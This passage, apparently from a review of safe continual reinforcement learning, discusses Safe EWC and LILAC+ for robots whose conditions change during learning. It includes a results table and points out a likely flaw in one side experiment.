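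The arrangement also does not meet the single-life rule, because the guide takes over from the student only after the first cost in an episode. This can limit the damage from the first mistake but cannot prevent it.

### When the system changes during learning

A system can also change while the agent is controlling it. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built three tests of this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. In two of them, a simulated robot runs under a speed limit and loses or regains legs every million steps. In the third, a robot arm switches between closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer every two million steps, with a mug of coffee in the way. Earlier conditions return, so the tests also measure forgetting, which is how much less reward an agent earns than when it last met the same condition.

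Their method, Safe EWC, combines two simple ideas. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward, and it adds a term to the loss that protects what the agent learned before:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a parameter of the policy network, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of an earlier condition, and $F_i$ measures how much the parameter mattered to the agent's actions in that condition. The term makes important parameters hard to change while leaving the others free. PPO+EWC in the table uses this term without subtracting the cost. CPPO-PID is a Lagrangian version of PPO. All results are averages over five seeds, and forgetting is given as a fraction of the range between initial and final reward.

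| Method | Two-legged runner: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Four-legged runner: reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.02 | 9,181 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.01 | 11,062 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.30 | 886 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.01 | 801 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.05 | 312 |

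Protecting old knowledge did not by itself make the agent safe, as the costs of PPO+EWC show. CPO had low costs but forgot a lot, which agrees with an earlier paper from the same group, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025). Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both robots. Its advantage is convincing on the four-legged robot, but on the two-legged robot the standard deviation of Safe EWC's cost, 452, is larger than the cost itself.

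Violations rose at the start of each new condition for every method Coursey and colleagues compared, even though the speed limit never changed. In the arm test, CPO's constraint cost jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so its arm had fewer chances to knock over a mug.

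Measuring safety by a speed limit also misses some of the danger. A robot that has just lost a leg and can no longer run can't exceed the limit, so bad control looks safe. In the glucose systems, bad control after a change could cause an overdose.

One of the paper's side experiments may contain a mistake. Coursey and colleagues tried adding the cost penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and concluded that the penalty was too weak in that form. But the published results are identical, to the last digit, to those of PPO+EWC with no penalty. That would happen if the cost entered the loss as a number that didn't depend on the policy's parameters, since such a number cannot affect training, however large its weight.

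These tests are easier than real use because the agent knows when each change happens and its limits are soft, so it may briefly exceed them. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows about each change. Its method, LILAC+, estimates the current conditions, forecasts the next ones, and tightens the constraints when the agent may not be able to adapt in time. In a simulated motorway merge, LILAC+ had fewer violations than methods with fixed constraints or no constraints, but Tomashevskiy notes that this result depends on how well the agent estimates the conditions.
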